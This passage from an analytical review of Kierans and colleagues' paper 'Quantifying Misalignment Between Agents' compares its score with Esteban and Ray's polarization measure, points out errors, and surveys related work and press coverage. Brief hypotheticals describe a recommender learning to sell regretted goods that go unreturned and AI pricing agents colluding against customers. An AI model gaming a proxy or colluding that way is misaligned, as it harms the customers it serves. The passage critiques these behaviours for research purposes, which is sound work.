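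The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray addressed this difference in *On the Measurement of Polarization* (1994). In their account, polarization depends on how far people feel from other groups, but also on how strongly they identify with their own, and identification grows with the size of the group. With $p_i$ for the share of the population in group $i$ and $d_{ij}$ for the distance between two groups, their measure is proportional to

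$$\sum_i\sum_j p_i^{1+\alpha}\,p_j\,d_{ij}$$

$\alpha$ sets how much identification matters. They allow values above 0 and up to about 1.6. If $\alpha$ were 0 and every distance between different groups were 1, the formula would give the chance that two random draws come from different groups. For a large population with full weights, this chance equals the misalignment score. The score thus includes the distance between groups but leaves out identification.

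The following table compares the two for equal groups, with $\alpha$ set to 1 and the polarization measure rescaled so that two equal groups score 1.

| Equal, mutually opposed groups | Misalignment score | Polarization |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.36 |

The exact scores depend on $\alpha$, but two camps score higher than ten whenever $\alpha$ is above about 0.37. Esteban and Ray designed their measure for attributes such as income, whose values lie along a line, so treating all groups as equally far apart is an adaptation of it.

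Kierans and colleagues do not cite Esteban and Ray in the proceedings. Their score correctly gives the chance that two random members of the ten-faction population will disagree, and it is not wrong for failing to measure polarization. But the difference matters because they recommend the model for much wider uses. In the 2022 workshop paper, they named political polarization as one of the situations it could capture, and in the proceedings they extend its scope to "global conflicts". They had also mentioned rescaling the score to run from 0 to 1 for any number of goals. Two camps and ten factions would then both score about 1, so the score would still not identify the more polarized group.

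## Who has reviewed, cited or discussed the paper?

Web and arXiv searches in early December 2026, by title, authors and DOI (the paper's permanent identifier), found no public reviews of the paper, no papers citing it and no press articles about it by anyone other than Kierans. They also found no count from a citation index, so the number of citations is unknown.

Kierans and colleagues thanked the NeurIPS workshop's reviewers in their 2023 manuscript, and AAAI is a peer-reviewed conference, so reviewers did read the work. But the public record pages for the workshop paper and the proceedings version contain no reviews, and a search of OpenReview, a site where many conferences post reviews, found none.

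AAAI's reviewers and organisers thought the paper worth publishing at a major conference, but acceptance doesn't mean that they checked every formula. The proceedings still contain at least two mistakes, the upper bound that small groups exceed and the incorrect sentence about zero weights. Reviewers also couldn't have judged how well the measure works on real disputes, because the authors had not tried it on any.

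The 2022 workshop paper and the text published since June 2024 have the same main title, so anyone counting citations will have to separate them. A citation for the idea of drawing two random agents could refer to either, but a citation for the weighted score can only refer to the later text.

Web searches often miss citations because reference lists tend to be in PDF files. Reading the reference lists of the papers most likely to cite this one is more reliable.

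### Papers on the same question

Three papers from 2025 and 2026 discuss whom an AI system is aligned with, or how to study misalignment among many agents. None of them cites Kierans and colleagues, but all three cite Iason Gabriel's 2020 article *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, which Kierans and colleagues also cite.

The closest paper in subject is *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) by LaCroix, a philosopher at Durham University. He argues that one should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost. He cites a different paper from the same issue of the AAAI proceedings, printed about sixty pages before "Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents".

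LaCroix starts from the principal–agent problem in economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who may have different interests or know things the principal doesn't. He describes three "axes" along which misalignment can arise in AI systems. The misalignment score captures them to very different degrees.

| LaCroix's axis | What goes wrong | Effect on the misalignment score |
|---|---|---|
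| Objectives | The system's formal objective is a poor substitute for what people want from it | Raises the score only if the analyst enters the system's real goal, not the intended one |
| Information | People can't observe or verify what the system does | None |
| Principals | The people involved want different things | Raises the score |

Two recommenders with the same goals would get the same score even if customers could inspect one but not the other. According to LaCroix, that difference alone can cause misalignment.

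The two papers fit together well on the third axis. LaCroix warns that a system can suit its "shareholders", meaning developers, companies and regulators, while harming the "stakeholders" it affects. The shopping example shows this pattern in household goods, where the recommender's weighted conflict is 0.697 with the customer and 0.251 with the retailer. These two figures are a better answer to LaCroix's "for whom" than the group's overall score.

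But LaCroix also argues against measurement of this kind, although he doesn't discuss this particular measure. He reasons that measuring how far a system's objective is from the true one requires first writing down the true one. Nobody can do that for complex social goals, which is why developers use a substitute. If they had a reliable measure of the gap, they could use it to build a better substitute. He concludes that for sufficiently complex objectives, measuring degrees of misalignment is "impossible in principle".

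That conclusion seems too strong. People can often recognise a bad result without being able to write a rule that would have prevented it. The late-night shopper could not have listed in advance every purchase they would regret, yet the refund is evidence that something went wrong. Refund rates could show that one recommender serves customers worse than another, even though nobody can fully describe what customers want.

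LaCroix's argument is more convincing once developers optimise the measure. A recommender trained to avoid refunds might learn to sell things that people regret but don't bother to return. His argument is also a reason not to read much into a conflict value such as 0.9. An analyst may have good grounds for saying that household goods cause more conflict than groceries, but not for assigning exact values.

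### Many agents and many communities

One of the three main recommendations in the position paper *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) is to develop metrics and evaluation frameworks for misalignment in systems of interacting AI agents. Kierans and colleagues had published something close to this a few months earlier. According to the position paper, existing simulations mostly test cooperation, competition or problem-solving, and none is designed to show how agents drift away from human values as they interact. Both papers cite *Cooperate or Collapse*, a 2024 simulation of a society of language-model agents, and Kierans and colleagues list it among the simulations their measure could be applied to.

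The score would meet only part of this request. *The Coming Crisis* is mainly about behavior that emerges from interaction, such as agents learning to keep prices high together, and the misalignment score could fall when that happens. Suppose four pricing agents compete for the same four customers, with all weights at 1. If each pair of pricing agents is in full conflict, each pricing agent has a conflict value of 0.5 with each customer, and the customers don't conflict with each other, the score is 0.50. If the pricing agents then collude, so that the conflict between them disappears and their conflict with each customer rises to 0.75, the score drops to 0.43 although the customers are worse off. An analyst would notice the problem only by looking separately at the conflict between pricing agents and customers.

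Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, are more concerned with who decides how models are aligned. They argue that current methods align language models with the norms of a narrow group and impose those norms on everyone else. Like Kierans and colleagues, they think alignment depends on context. They argue that centrally organised participation may suit voting advice applications, which help voters find a party that matches their views. For computer-controlled characters in video games, they think communities should have more direct control over how the games represent them.

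The misalignment score could be used to measure how much people disagree in each of these contexts, but not to decide who should settle the disagreement. Peter and Devlin want researchers to test how effectively communities can control the knowledge that language models generate. Such a test would need to measure control, but the score has no term for power.

They also warn against treating all moral beliefs as equally valid within their own communities, and give the example of communities that advocate violence against others. The misalignment score has no protection against this. If every member of a group, including its AI system, shares the goal of attacking outsiders, the score is 0 unless the analyst also includes the outsiders.

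Two broader papers from 2026 raise points that apply to the measure, though it is unknown whether either cites it. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and use "preferences" instead. They worry that this reduces complex, culturally situated ideas to binary choices. Kierans and colleagues also use goals and weighted preferences rather than defining values, although their conflict values allow for degrees.

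The other, a position paper titled *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), asks researchers to distinguish the ideal of alignment from the "alignment proxies" they use in experiments. The misalignment score is such a proxy, and calling a score of 0 "perfect alignment" blurs the distinction.

### Press coverage

The press coverage consists of one article by Kierans and copies of it. In *Getting AIs working toward human goals*, Kierans (2025) summarised the paper for The Conversation, a non-profit outlet where academics write about research. Worddisk, which reposts articles, dates it to 14 April 2025, three days after the proceedings came out. Stuff, in South Africa, republished it the next day, and the New Zealand site NZCity on 23 April. The American radio station AM 590 The Answer has a copy on its website.

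Bizz Buzz, an Indian business-news site, published the version with the most changes, *What Happens When AI Has To Choose Between You And Someone Else?* (2025). The headline and introduction are new, but the rest is Kierans's article with small cuts. The paper doesn't answer the headline's question, because its score measures conflict and contains no rule for how an AI system should choose.

Kierans makes the related claim that the measure gives developers and safety teams "a framework to balance competing stakeholder interests". It can help them see where interests compete, but using it to balance those interests is riskier because the lowest score may come from siding with the majority. Suppose that seven people want one thing, three want something incompatible, and an AI system can adopt any goal. With full weights, the possible scores for the group of eleven, including the system, are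 as follows.

| The AI system's goal | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| The same as the seven people's | 0.44 |
| A compromise, with a conflict value of 0.5 with each side | 0.47 |
| The same as the three people's | 0.51 |

The compromise scores worse than taking the majority's side. It would score better only if its conflict value with each side were below 0.3. A developer who tried only to minimise the score would therefore often ignore the minority.

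In the same example, when the AI system sides with the majority, 42 of the 48 ordered pairs in conflict consist of two people, so most of the score comes from human disagreement that would exist without the machine. The article's subheading is therefore wrong to describe the technique as quantifying "how far off human and machine are from each other".

NZCity's copy includes Kierans's disclosures. He has worked as an independent contractor in OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, whose members test the company's models for weaknesses, and has received research funding from the Future of Life Institute. A US National Science Foundation programme run in collaboration with Amazon partly funded the research. Amazon's involvement is relevant because the paper's main example is a retailer's recommender, though the example is not flattering to retailers. Bizz Buzz omits these disclosures and mentions only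 the author's university.

Kierans had also described the project as his current research in his Future of Life Institute profile, and said he wanted to work next on measuring intelligence and honesty in AI. This is also his own account of his work rather than independent discussion.

### Forums and code

LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, the EA Forum and the University of Connecticut's news pages were not searched individually in December 2026. They are likely places for discussion of the paper, so some may exist there. The AAAI poster's page on Underline, a site that hosts conference presentations, is open to comments but shows none publicly.

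It is also unknown whether anyone has reused the code. Kierans and colleagues link to a GitHub repository belonging to Dori-Hacohen's lab, but the searches found neither its page nor any project based on it. Researchers could still use the measure without the repository, because the paper includes the simulation's algorithms. These accept preset values as well as random ones, so someone with survey data could enter people's actual goals and weights.
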